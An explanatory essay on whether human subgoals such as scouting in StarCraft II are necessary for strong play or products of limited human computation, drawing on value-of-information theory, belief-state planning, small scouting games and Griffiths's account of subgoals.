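# Are human subgoals such as scouting necessary for strong play, or products of human cognitive limits?

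## What would it mean for a human subgoal to be necessary?

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player mines resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. A "fog of war" hides everything that isn't near a player's own units, so early in many games a player takes one worker off mining and sends it across the map to look at the enemy base. This is called scouting, and it is one of many subgoals, or smaller tasks, into which humans divide a game. Chess players fight for the centre of the board, and poker players sometimes bet to find out how strong an opponent's hand is. Programs now beat the best humans at several of these games. Whether such a program has to pursue the same subgoals depends on why humans pursue them.

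Scouting with a worker for two minutes sets a player back about 90 minerals (the game's main currency), according to *Scouting*, a page in Liquipedia, an online encyclopedia of the game. Most of that is mining that the worker does not do. Scouting can also delay the first supply building. In the forum thread *scouting vs random analysis*, a player calculated that, in an older version of the game, sending a very early scout leaves a player 36 minerals short when it is time for that building. Nine workers, each mining two thirds of a mineral per second, need six seconds to make that up. Scouting also takes attention because the player has to steer the worker away from enemy units, which Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* treats as a test of unit control. Even so, scouts often die before they have seen everything, as *Clear the Fog* (2018), a paper on StarCraft programs, points out.

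In return, the player learns what to prepare for. Few workers and many troop-producing buildings suggest an early all-out attack. A nearly empty base suggests that the opponent has built elsewhere, perhaps close to the player's base. An opponent who is not collecting gas, the resource for advanced units, will usually add a second base soon. Skilled players give scouting a high priority because without this knowledge they risk attacks they are not ready for, according to *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012).

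Yet strong players disagree about the worker scout. Liquipedia recommends it to weaker players, who often cannot hold off a surprise attack, and adds that players in the higher leagues often skip it when their opening is safe against such attacks. In two games of a 2013 championship, the professional player Welmu did not scout his opponent for six minutes, though he did check for hidden buildings. Players of the Zerg, one of the game's three races, can also scout without a worker by sending flying units called Overlords.

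### The terms

A subgoal is an intermediate result that a player pursues because it helps reach the final goal, such as winning. Scouting, in the broad sense, means spending time or resources to observe what an opponent has hidden, so it includes a poker bet made to gain information.

Scouting in this sense requires hidden information. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which every player sees the whole position. A chess player may wonder what the opponent intends, but there are no hidden pieces to find. Poker and StarCraft are games of imperfect information, in which some players cannot see part of the position. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) attributes StarCraft's imperfect information to the map being only partly visible and to players not knowing all of each other's actions.

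The value of scouting depends on what opponents tend to do. If nobody ever attacked early, scouting for an early attack would waste a worker's time, but if nobody ever scouted, attacking early would become attractive. Game theorists handle this circularity with equilibrium strategies, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third, because an opponent can exploit a player who favours rock by playing paper. *AlphaStar* (2019), in which the AI laboratory DeepMind describes its StarCraft program of the same name, compares StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because neither game has a single best strategy. Anyone who claims that strong players must scout therefore has to specify the opponents, and the hardest opponents to fool are those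 who play an equilibrium strategy.

The best-known programs for perfect-information games follow the design of AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network takes a position *s* and returns **p**, a probability for each legal move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). A search then plays out many continuations from the current position. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and a high value, and moves it has rarely tried. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the move probabilities keep the search narrow, and the value estimate keeps it shallow because the search can use the estimate instead of playing on to the end.

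AlphaZero learned by self-play, which is training in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. It began with random moves. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing large. Here *z* is the actual result of the game and **π** is the distribution over moves that the search arrived at. The network thus learns to predict results and to anticipate its own search. No term in the formula rewards holding the centre or keeping the king safe. If something like a human subgoal turns up in the play of such a program, it did not come from human games.

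### Strict necessity and costly omission

Researchers in automated planning have an exact definition of a necessary subgoal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) calls a fact a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. For example, if a robot has to put block C on block A, and block D is sitting on C, every plan must first clear C, so the fact that nothing is on C is a landmark. The paper distinguishes landmarks from "reasonable" orderings, such as building a tower from the bottom up to avoid taking it apart again, which a plan can violate and still succeed.

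Landmarks are defined for tasks without an opponent, but the idea also applies to some game positions. When White has a king and one pawn against a lone king, White cannot give checkmate without first promoting the pawn, which means moving it to the far side of the board, where it becomes a stronger piece.

Few human subgoals are necessary in this strict sense. Even mining is doubtful. StarCraft players need resources to build anything, but a player who attacked immediately with the starting workers might win without building. Scouting is clearly not necessary in this sense, because a player who guesses the opponent's plan can win without scouting. For most subgoals, a weaker definition is more useful. A subgoal is necessary for strong play if the best a player can do without it, over many games against strong opponents, is clearly worse than the best they can do with it. This kind of necessity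 comes in degrees, so anyone who calls a subgoal necessary should be able to say how much worse play is without it.

A player may have to pass through a state without having to aim at it. Hoffmann and colleagues use landmarks to split a planning task into smaller ones, which reduces the planner's work. They see little point in doing this for planners that guarantee the shortest plan, because splitting the task loses that guarantee. Someone who could calculate a pawn ending to its last move would promote the pawn as one move in a winning line, and would not need to treat promotion as a separate goal.

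### Four explanations of a human subgoal

**The game requires the subgoal.** Pawn promotion in the ending just described is a clear example. The rules make it necessary, so every player who wins that ending promotes a pawn, whatever their memory or speed. Scouting may be necessary in the weaker sense, because a player cannot calculate from their own half of the map which of several possible buildings the opponent has put up.

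**A subgoal could be necessary because any player with limited computation needs it.** Chess players, for example, count material, valuing a queen at about nine pawns, a rook at five, and a bishop or knight at three. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why they need such approximations. With perfect play, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. But to find the value of the opening position by brute force, a machine would have to go through some 10<sup>120</sup> continuations, which would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years at a million per second. Players therefore judge positions by rough signs, and Shannon held that most maxims of good play are claims about how to evaluate a position. Two players of unlimited intellect would need none of these maxims, because they could work out the result before the first move.

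Control of the centre is another such sign, and Plaat lists it with material and mobility among the useful rules of thumb for chess programs. Superhuman machines are also limited players in Shannon's sense. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, a tiny number compared with 10<sup>120</sup>. This explanation suggests that machines also rely on shortcuts, though not necessarily the human ones. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths has made a general argument about human intelligence based on such limits.

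**A subgoal may be useful only because of human limits.** Card players sort their hand by suit. The order of the cards doesn't change which plays are legal or good, but sorting makes the hand easier to read and remember. It doesn't help a program that stores the hand as a list in memory. StarCraft has a more demanding example, which DeepMind calls an "economy of attention". A human sees one part of the map at a time and must keep deciding where to point the camera. We should expect machines to lack such subgoals unless their designers impose the same limits, for example by making a program work through a camera view or by slowing its reactions.

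**It is custom.** Go players customarily place the first stone in the upper right corner (Dowsey, 1981, *Etiquette, Attitudes & Advice*, *British Go Journal*). The rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so the choice of corner cannot affect the result. AlphaGo's designers used this symmetry in training. The custom is more a habit than an aim, but it shows that a regularity in expert play can have no bearing on strength. A program that learns from human game records may well pick it up. Similarly, DeepMind attributes AlphaStar's modest number of actions per minute partly to the human replays used at the start of its training. A program that learns by self-play from random moves cannot pick up human habits this way.

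Several of these explanations can apply to one subgoal, and more than one probably applies to the worker scout. All players have a reason to scout because the map hides the enemy base. Weak players have an additional reason, because they act too slowly to recover from a surprise. Many players also scout at a fixed moment because the opening they memorised includes it. A player who acted faster and had no memorised opening might scout at different times and more or less often, but still scout.

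### Behaviour, representation and need

People arguing about machines and human subgoals often conflate three claims: that a machine appears to pursue a subgoal, that it represents the subgoal internally, and that it needs the subgoal to play well. Any of these can be true without the others.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program represented that aim. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) explains how this could happen. A program might consider its least valuable pieces first and the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If its scoring also favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will repeatedly run out of acceptable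 moves with the lesser pieces and bring out the queen, though nobody intended this. In another of Cummins's cases, the cause is partly outside the program, because good opponents draw the queen out by attacking the knights that it has to protect.

Cummins also denied that a program represents an aim merely because it executes a matching instruction. He held that a system represents a rule only if it can use the rule as a premise in reasoning. He compared how a novice and an expert deal with an appliance that won't start. The novice recalls that appliances need power and infers that the plug needs checking, while the expert just checks the plug. To an onlooker they do the same thing, which is a reason for caution about inferring represented aims from behavior, in human experts as well as machines.

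It is easy to find programs that represent a subgoal with no evidence that they need it. The StarCraft II bot in *TStarBots* (2018) has a hand-written scouting module. It sends Overlords to mineral fields and a worker to the site of the enemy's first additional base, then lists the enemy units they find so that other parts of the program can infer the enemy's strategy. The programmers included the module because they thought scouting was worthwhile, so its presence is evidence of their opinion. A subgoal can also be necessary without being represented. An endgame tablebase, a database giving the perfect move for every chess position with few pieces, promotes a pawn whenever a win requires it, but it contains only positions with their results and moves.

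The three claims need different evidence. Game records can provide evidence about behaviour if analysts look at more than a unit's path. A player may have sent a worker into the enemy base to occupy a gas deposit and deny it to the opponent. If the player sent it to scout, their later choices should depend on what it saw. In a match described by Liquipedia, the Zerg player CatZ found that his opponent had opened with an early second base and a particular first building, and he responded by expanding to three bases before building the structure that would let him produce soldiers. If he would have opened that way whatever he found, the trip would only have looked like scouting.

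To find out whether a program represents a subgoal, researchers have to examine how it works internally. They can read the code of a hand-written program. For neural networks, they use concept probing, which tests whether a simple model can read a human concept from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter those activations and see whether the network's choice of moves changes.

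Need is the hardest of the three to establish. The direct test is to forbid the behaviour, let the program retrain under the ban, and measure how much strength it loses. Without retraining, the test mostly measures disruption, because the program learned the rest of its play with scouting available. A single player who is as strong as any other without pursuing a subgoal refutes the claim that strong play requires it. Finding many strong players who all pursue the subgoal is much weaker evidence for the claim, because they may simply have learned it from the same human games.

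## When is scouting worth its cost to a perfect player?

In a game small enough to solve on paper, we can calculate what scouting is worth by comparing the best result a player can get with it to the best result without it. The calculation assumes a perfect player, who knows the rules and the odds and reasons without error or effort. If this player scouts, scouting does more than make up for human limits.

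### The value of information

Suppose a StarCraft player plays against strangers online. A quarter of them rush, attacking very early with everything they have. The others open economically, building up before they fight. The player can either defend or expand to a second base. The table gives invented chances of winning.

| | Opponent rushes | Opponent opens economically |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.80 | 0.40 |
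| Expand | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A player who cannot look wins half the time with either choice. Defending, for example, wins ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.5. A player who sees the opponent's opening first can defend against the rushes and expand against everyone else, which wins ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.65. The difference, 0.15, is the value of information. In general, it is the expected payoff of the best choice after observing, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without observing:

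Σ<sub>*o*</sub> Pr(*o*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*) | *o*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*)]

Here *o* is an observation, *a* is an action and *u*(*a*) is its payoff. *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (Ponssard, 1974) gives the usual interpretation, that this quantity is the most a decision-maker would pay for the observation. Our player should scout if the trip lowers the chance of winning by less than 15 percentage points.

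When nobody reacts to the observer, the value of information is never negative, because the player can ignore the observation and do what they would have done anyway. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell extends this to unreliable observations. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) explains that, under this theorem, adding noise to a signal never raises the expected payoff of a single rational decision-maker.

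Scouting has no value when the same action is best after every possible observation. If a fraction *q* of opponents rush, seeing the opening is worth 0.6*q* when *q* is at most one quarter, and 0.2(1 − *q*) above that. Its value is highest at one quarter, where defending and expanding are equally good without scouting, and zero if opponents always rush or never do. An observation can be informative and still have no value. If one opponent in twelve rushes, for example, a glimpse of an unusual building might raise the probability of a rush to one in five. Expanding is still the best choice because the probability remains below one in four.

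### Planning with belief states

Most games involve many decisions, and what a player sees early may only become useful much later. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the standard model for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s* that the agent cannot see directly. An action *a* moves the world to a new state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) and gives the agent a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). The agent then receives an observation *o* with probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), which depends on the action and the new state.

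Since the agent doesn't know the state, it keeps a belief state *b*, a probability for each state given everything observed so far. After each action and observation it updates the belief state by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum is the probability of arriving in *s*′, the factor *O* weights it by how likely the observation is in *s*′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

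Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that hits the end of the corridor stays in place. At first the robot gives each non-goal cell a probability of one third. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities for cells one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Just by moving and not seeing the goal, the robot has learned that it is probably at the east end. *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tower-defence model in which a defender can also learn from seeing nothing. If the defender's sensors are certain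 to detect an attack from one direction and they detect nothing, the attack must be coming from another.

The belief state contains everything in the past that matters for the future, so the agent can plan over belief states as if they were ordinary states. With γ as a discount on later rewards, the value of a belief state under the best policy is

*V*(*b*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*o*</sub> Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *V*(*b*′) ]

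where *b*′ is the updated belief state after *a* and *o*. The first sum is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of the situations that may follow. Nothing in the formula rewards information for its own sake. Scouting usually lowers the first sum, because it costs something, and may raise the second, because it leads to belief states in which the player can choose better.

Suppose scouting lowers our online player's chance of winning by 0.05. If a quarter of opponents rush, defending and expanding both score 0.50, while scouting scores 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, so the player scouts. If only one opponent in twenty rushes, expanding scores 0.58 and scouting 0.56, so the player expands without scouting. With these payoffs, scouting is the best choice when the probability of a rush is between one twelfth and three quarters. If a programmer gave a program a bonus for seeing the enemy base,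 it would also scout outside this range and win less. A perfect player values information only as a means to winning, which fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of information as an instrumental value.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that their model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and one that drives on may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing. In their words, optimal behaviour involves "something akin to a 'value of information' calculation, only more complex". It also requires the agent to keep track of its uncertainty. An agent that plans only for the most likely state would ignore a rush that has a one-in-four chance of coming, and so would see no reason to scout.

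A perfect player will therefore scout when doing so improves its expected result, but it does not need scouting as a separate goal. An important limitation for games is that the model takes the probabilities that govern the world as given, whereas a good opponent changes them.

### A scouting game

Now suppose the player faces one strong opponent instead of the strangers. The opponent chooses between rushing and opening economically, knows all the payoffs, and wants the player to lose. If the player cannot scout, then in equilibrium the opponent rushes a quarter of the time, the player defends half the time, and each wins half the games. The player would always defend if the opponent rushed more often, and always expand if the opponent rushed less often.

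The player now has a third option, scouting, which reveals the opening the opponent has committed to. The player then makes the best reply, but scouting reduces the player's payoff by 0.05.

| | Opponent rushes | Opponent opens economically |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Expand | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Scout, then reply | 0.75 | 0.55 |

If the opponent kept rushing in a quarter of games, the player would scout every game and win 60% of them. The opponent does better by rushing less, and in the new equilibrium rushes in one game in twelve. The player scouts in two thirds of games, expands without scouting in the other third, and never defends without having seen a rush. Against a rush, the player wins ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.20 of games, and against an economic opening, ⅔ × 0.55 + ⅓ × 0.60. Both come to about 56.7%, so the opponent cannot gain by switching.

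Scouting therefore gives this player a net gain of about 6.7 percentage points. This is the loss from omitting it, which the previous section used to define necessity. Much of the benefit comes from deterrence. If the player stopped scouting and always expanded, the opponent would rush every time and win 80% of the games. Someone watching the games could miss this benefit, because eleven out of twelve scouting trips find an economic opening, after which the player expands, just as they would have without scouting.

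At any cost *c* above zero and below 0.15, the player still scouts two thirds of the time, but the opponent now rushes with frequency 5*c*/3. This is just often enough to make seeing the opening worth exactly what it costs. The player's chance of winning is 0.6 − 2*c*/3. When *c* reaches 0.15, the opponent is back to rushing one quarter of the time and scouting adds nothing.

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, analyse a more flexible version. One player pays an "oracle" for a chance of learning the opponent's choice, and paying more raises that chance. The oracle is always truthful but sometimes gives no answer. As the price of information falls, the players alternate between two kinds of response. In some price ranges, the informed player buys more information and the opponent's strategy stays the same. In others, the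 informed player holds the chance of an answer constant and the opponent shifts from risky choices towards safer ones. Our game shows only the shift to safer play, because its scout always sees everything. Young and Belmonte also find that information is worth nothing against an opponent who always makes the same choice, since the player can already prepare the best reply.

### Strength can replace scouting

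Suppose the player becomes much better at controlling units in battle. Expanding now wins 90% of games against a rush and 95% against an economic opening, while defending wins 85% and 70%. Expanding is best against both, so nothing a scout might report would change the player's choice, and scouting is worthless even if it takes no resources. The opponent rushes because that loses less often than an economic opening, and the player expands without scouting and wins 90% of the time. Similarly, according to Liquipedia, players in the higher leagues often skip the worker scout when their opening is safe.

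Greater strength does not always have this effect. If it had raised every number in the original table by 0.1, seeing the opening would still be worth 0.15 at the old odds. Strength replaces scouting only where it makes one reply good enough against everything the opponent might do. That depends partly on the opponent, since a program that can expand safely against any human may not be able to do so against a copy of itself.

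### When information hurts

Information can leave a player worse off if others know the player has it and act on that knowledge. In an economic example from Bertschinger and colleagues, two firms make the same product at the same cost, and each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. If one firm, the follower, instead sees how much the leader has produced before deciding, the follower's profit falls.

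For example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the firms' total quantity. If neither firm sees the other's quantity before choosing its own, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the follower can see the leader's quantity first, the leader produces 6. The follower's best reply is 3, so the price is 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns only 9. A follower who could commit to producing 4 regardless would still earn 16, because the leader's best reply to 4 is 4. But once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the follower 8 instead of 9.

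The leader produces more only because it knows the follower will look. If the follower saw the quantity secretly, the leader would still produce 4 and the follower would lose nothing. More generally, secret information doesn't change how others behave, so it can't hurt a perfect player, who can ignore it just as a single decision-maker can.

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information never hurts a player, even if the opponent knows about it (Rosenberg, de Meyer and Lehrer, 2010, *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*). Each player has an equilibrium strategy that secures at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, and a player who receives extra information can still use that strategy. If the information is secret, the opponent keeps playing as before and the player may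 find a better reply. An opponent who knows about the information may adapt, but cannot push the player below the amount already secured. The producers have no such guarantee, because producing 4 earns 16 only if the other firm also produces 4.

The guarantee covers what the player learns, but acting on that information may reveal it to an opponent. Ponssard analyses two firms pricing a new product. The first firm sets its price, and the second sees that price before setting its own. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. The firms' combined profit is 9 in a good market and 6 in a bad one, whatever they charge, so one firm's gain is the other's loss. Without a market study, the first firm's expected profit is 3.5, and a study that both firms read doesn't change that. If only the first firm reads the study, its expected profit rises to about 4.05, even though its rival knows that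 it bought one.

To earn the extra profit, the first firm has to hide some of what it knows. If it always set a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, its rival could infer the study's result from the price. In equilibrium it sets the low price in 8 of 11 good markets and 2 of 11 bad ones, so its rival can only partly infer the result. Sharing the study can even reduce the first firm's expected profit, because its rival learns from it. If the chance of a bad market is only one in five, the first firm expects a profit of 5 without a study and 4.4 with a shared one.

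Repeated play makes the problem worse, because each time a player uses private information, the opponent gets more evidence about it. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* reports laboratory experiments in which people played zero-sum games repeatedly. The measured value of private information did not always match the theory, but it was never negative, and it fell as the number of repetitions rose. Poker players also have to weigh using information against revealing it, even in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards.

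### Buying information or buying strength

A player with limited resources has to decide how to divide them between scouts and soldiers. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) studies this choice in a model inspired by a problem from the Dutch ministry of defence, in which a drone may spot enemy troops on their way to a battlefield.

Red and Blue send troops to a single field, and the larger force wins, with ties going to Blue. Each side can vary the number it sends as long as its average stays within its budget, which is *R* for Red and *B* for Blue. With probability *u*, Blue sees how many troops Red has sent before choosing its own number. Blue's sensible replies are then to send the same number and win, or to send nothing and save its troops for another occasion.

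Brethouwer and colleagues solve this game exactly. When Blue is the weaker side, its chance of winning is (*u* + *B*/*R*)/2 as long as *u* is no larger than *B*/*R*. Beyond that point the chance stays at *B*/*R*, and better scouting adds nothing, because Blue doesn't have enough troops to match every force it sees. When Blue is the stronger side, its chance of winning is

1 − (1 − *u*)² / (2(*B*/*R* − *u*))

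The formulas give the following chances of winning for Blue.

| Blue's strength relative to Red's | Blue never sees Red's troops | Blue sees them half the time | Blue always sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Double | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Ten times | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Perfect scouting helps Blue most when the two sides are equally strong. A much weaker Blue can't exploit what it sees, and a much stronger Blue would nearly always win anyway. If this carries over to other games, a program's easy wins over humans will be misleading evidence of how much scouting matters, and matches between equally strong programs would be a better test.

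Red's behaviour also depends on how much Blue can see. When Red is much stronger and Blue has plenty of scouts, Red sends the same number of troops every time, so that Blue learns nothing from scouting. When Red is weaker, it often sends no troops and occasionally sends a large force, hoping that Blue doesn't notice.

Brethouwer and colleagues then let Blue divide a budget between troops and scouting. Red's strength is 1, each unit of strength costs Blue 1, and raising *u* from 0 to 1 costs *c*. If *c* is below 1, Blue should buy both from the start. If *c* is above 1, Blue should buy only troops when its budget is small and add scouting when its budget is larger. For *c* = 2, the formulas give a threshold of 1.5, up to which Blue should buy only troops. With a budget of 2.25, Blue should spend 1 on scouting, enough to see Red half the time, and 1.25 on troops, which is less than it would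 spend on troops with a budget of 1.5. This wins about 83% of the time, compared with 78% if Blue spends everything on troops. With a budget of 1 + *c*, Blue can win every time because it can see everything Red does and match it.

The advice to spend heavily on scouting when the budget is large depends partly on the assumption that every increase in *u* costs the same. Brethouwer and colleagues point out that basic information is often cheap, while the last details are expensive. If no budget could buy perfect information, Blue could not guarantee victory by scouting, even with a large budget.

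Greater strength made scouting worthless in the StarCraft example, but in the Lotto game it only reduces the total that scouting can add, from 50 percentage points for equal armies to 5 when Blue is ten times as strong. Better unit control gave the StarCraft player one reply that was best against everything. More troops never do this for Blue, because the reply that wins with the fewest troops always depends on how many Red has sent. When Blue is the stronger side, a small increase in the chance of seeing Red's troops is worth more than an equal increase in relative strength. It is worth three times as much when Blue has twice Red's strength and no scouts.

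### Limits on what information can be worth

So far we have known the payoffs. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the most that better information could be worth to a single decision-maker when the payoffs are unspecified. They start from a tree of decisions and chance events in which the decision-maker cannot tell certain positions apart. They divide the best expected payoff with better information by the best expected payoff without it, and look for the non-negative payoffs that make this ratio as large as possible. The ratio is never below 1, because better information adds strategies without removing any.

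Their simplest example is a buyer who can't tell whether a used car is good or a "lemon", when both are equally likely. If buying a good car and refusing a lemon are each worth 1 and mistakes are worth 0, an uninformed buyer expects ½ and an informed buyer expects 1. The ratio is 2, and no other payoffs make it larger. The same limit holds for our StarCraft player with two possible replies. Against strangers who don't react, seeing the opening can at most double the chance of winning, whatever the numbers in the table. With the numbers above, it raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. More generally, if a player observes once and then replies once, the limit is the number of different replies available. With three replies, for example, scouting can at most triple the chance of winning, even if the enemy has twenty possible openings.

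The largest possible ratio is harder to calculate for longer trees. Berker and colleagues link two outcomes that an informed player can reach if no single plan would allow a player without the information to reach both. For perfect information, the largest possible ratio equals the size of the largest group of outcomes all linked to one another, provided that the player remembers everything they have seen and done. Finding this number is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the tree grows. Guaranteeing an estimate better than about 63% of the correct number is just as intractable. The calculation becomes manageable when the player can confuse only a few positions at a time.

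A player who scouts and then forgets the result has gained little. Berker and colleagues also ask how much perfect recall could be worth to a forgetful player, and they show that this can be harder to work out than the value of observation, unless several classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

These results concern the worst case over all payoffs. When the payoffs are known, a single decision-maker who forgets nothing can calculate the value of scouting by working backwards through the game tree, in time roughly proportional to the tree's size. Real games have trees too large for this, so actual players have to estimate what scouting is worth.

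## Do subgoals exist only because computation is limited?

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that people form subgoals because of the same shortage of computation, and that a player with enough computation would not need them.

His argument starts from three human limits. People have limited time to learn, because a life lasts less than a million hours; limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity; and limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These limits make each other worse, because someone short of time cannot add a second brain and can draw on other people's brains only by talking, writing or teaching.

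Machines need not share these limits. AlphaGo learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play. Engineers can add processors, and they can copy what one machine has learned to another.

Griffiths traces a different human ability to each limit. People learn from few examples because their time is short, and they have language and teaching because they cannot copy thoughts. Because their computation is scarce, they break problems into parts that they can solve separately, sometimes with solutions they already know. Griffiths thinks it is a mistake to see subgoals as a requirement for any intelligence, even though they are very common in human thinking and early researchers in artificial intelligence built them into their programs. With enough computation, he writes, a problem can be solved "by simply planning all the way to the final goal". As support, he points out that Go experts have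 difficulty finding aims behind some machine moves.

Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. No scrambled cube needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and he describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side first. A short booklet can explain these methods, which makes them easier to teach as well as to think through, so the limit on communication may also help to keep such subgoals in use.

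Griffiths states the trade-off formally with a theory called rational metareasoning, in which an agent chooses what to compute as well as what to do. The agent picks the computation *c* that maximises

max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x* | *a*) · *u*(*x*) − cost(*c*)

Here *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *x* of action *a* after doing the computation, and *u*(*x*) is how good that outcome is. If there is no penalty for computation, the agent should do whatever computation leads to the best decision, which in a puzzle means planning to the end. If the penalty is large, a rougher plan can score higher.

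### How much search a subgoal saves

Suppose a puzzle takes 12 moves to solve, with 10 choices at each move. A player who has no idea which moves are promising has 10<sup>12</sup> sequences to search, which takes more than eleven days at a million sequences per second. If the player knows three positions on the solution, after moves 3, 6 and 9, the task becomes four searches of three moves each. Each search has 10<sup>3</sup> sequences, so the total is 4,000, which takes four thousandths of a second.

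If a solution has *d* moves with *b* choices at each, *k* evenly spaced subgoals reduce the number of sequences to search from *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to (*k* + 1) · *b*<sup>*d*/(*k*+1)</sup>.

| Correct subgoals | Moves per search | Sequences in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 600 |

Choosing subgoals takes some knowledge, but even vague knowledge can greatly reduce the search. Suppose the player can only narrow each of the three subgoals to 100 candidate positions. One search from the start finds the first candidates within reach, and one search from each of the 300 candidates covers the rest of the solution. These 301 searches examine 301,000 sequences, still less than a millionth of the original number. But if a correct position is missing from the lists, the player may find only a longer solution, or none.

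Savings are much smaller when many sequences lead to the same positions, because a program that records the positions it has visited can skip the repeats. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) measured this on a small grid. Breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest squares before moving further out, visited 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with one. A\* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to try promising squares first, visited 28 without a subgoal and 13 with one. In both cases a well-placed subgoal cut the work by about half, compared with a factor of 250 million in the puzzle.

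A subgoal that isn't on the best path adds moves. Suppose the player's three subgoals lie on a 16-move solution to the same puzzle. The player examines 40,000 sequences in four searches of four moves, and so still finds a solution almost at once, but it is four moves longer than necessary. The extra moves hardly matter on a Rubik's cube, but they may decide the game in a race against an opponent. A subgoal can also lead to a dead end, as when a chess player goes out of their way to win a pawn and gets checkmated.

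Games are harder than this puzzle because the opponent chooses every second move, so a chess player can seldom aim for one exact position. A useful subgoal, such as winning a rook, must be achievable against any reply and worth having in whatever position results.

### Which subgoals people choose

If people use subgoals to save computation, they should prefer the ones that save the most. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) modeled and tested this idea in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In one of their examples, a person has to walk from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make. It may be easier to plan a route to a familiar café and continue from there, even if the walk is a little longer.

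The model scores each stretch of a trip by the length of the path and the time spent planning it. For a stretch from place *s* to subgoal *z*, the score is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = Σ<sub>π, *t*</sub> Pr(π, *t* | *s*, *z*) · (−|π| − *t*)

where π is the path that the search finds, |π| is its length and *t* is how long the search runs. The probability is there because some searches involve chance. A traveller with a set of possible subgoals chooses the next one to maximise the total score for the trip:

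*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*z*</sub> [*R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*)]

The traveller may also choose the final goal as *z*, which means planning straight to it. The best set of subgoals has the highest average *V* over all the trips the traveller might have to make. A central train station is therefore a better subgoal than a friend's house at the edge of town.

The best subgoals depend on how the traveller searches. The model includes a very crude search method, a random walk, which moves to a random neighbouring place at each step until it arrives. A subgoal usually makes this search slower, because the walk might otherwise have reached the goal by a route that doesn't pass through the subgoal.

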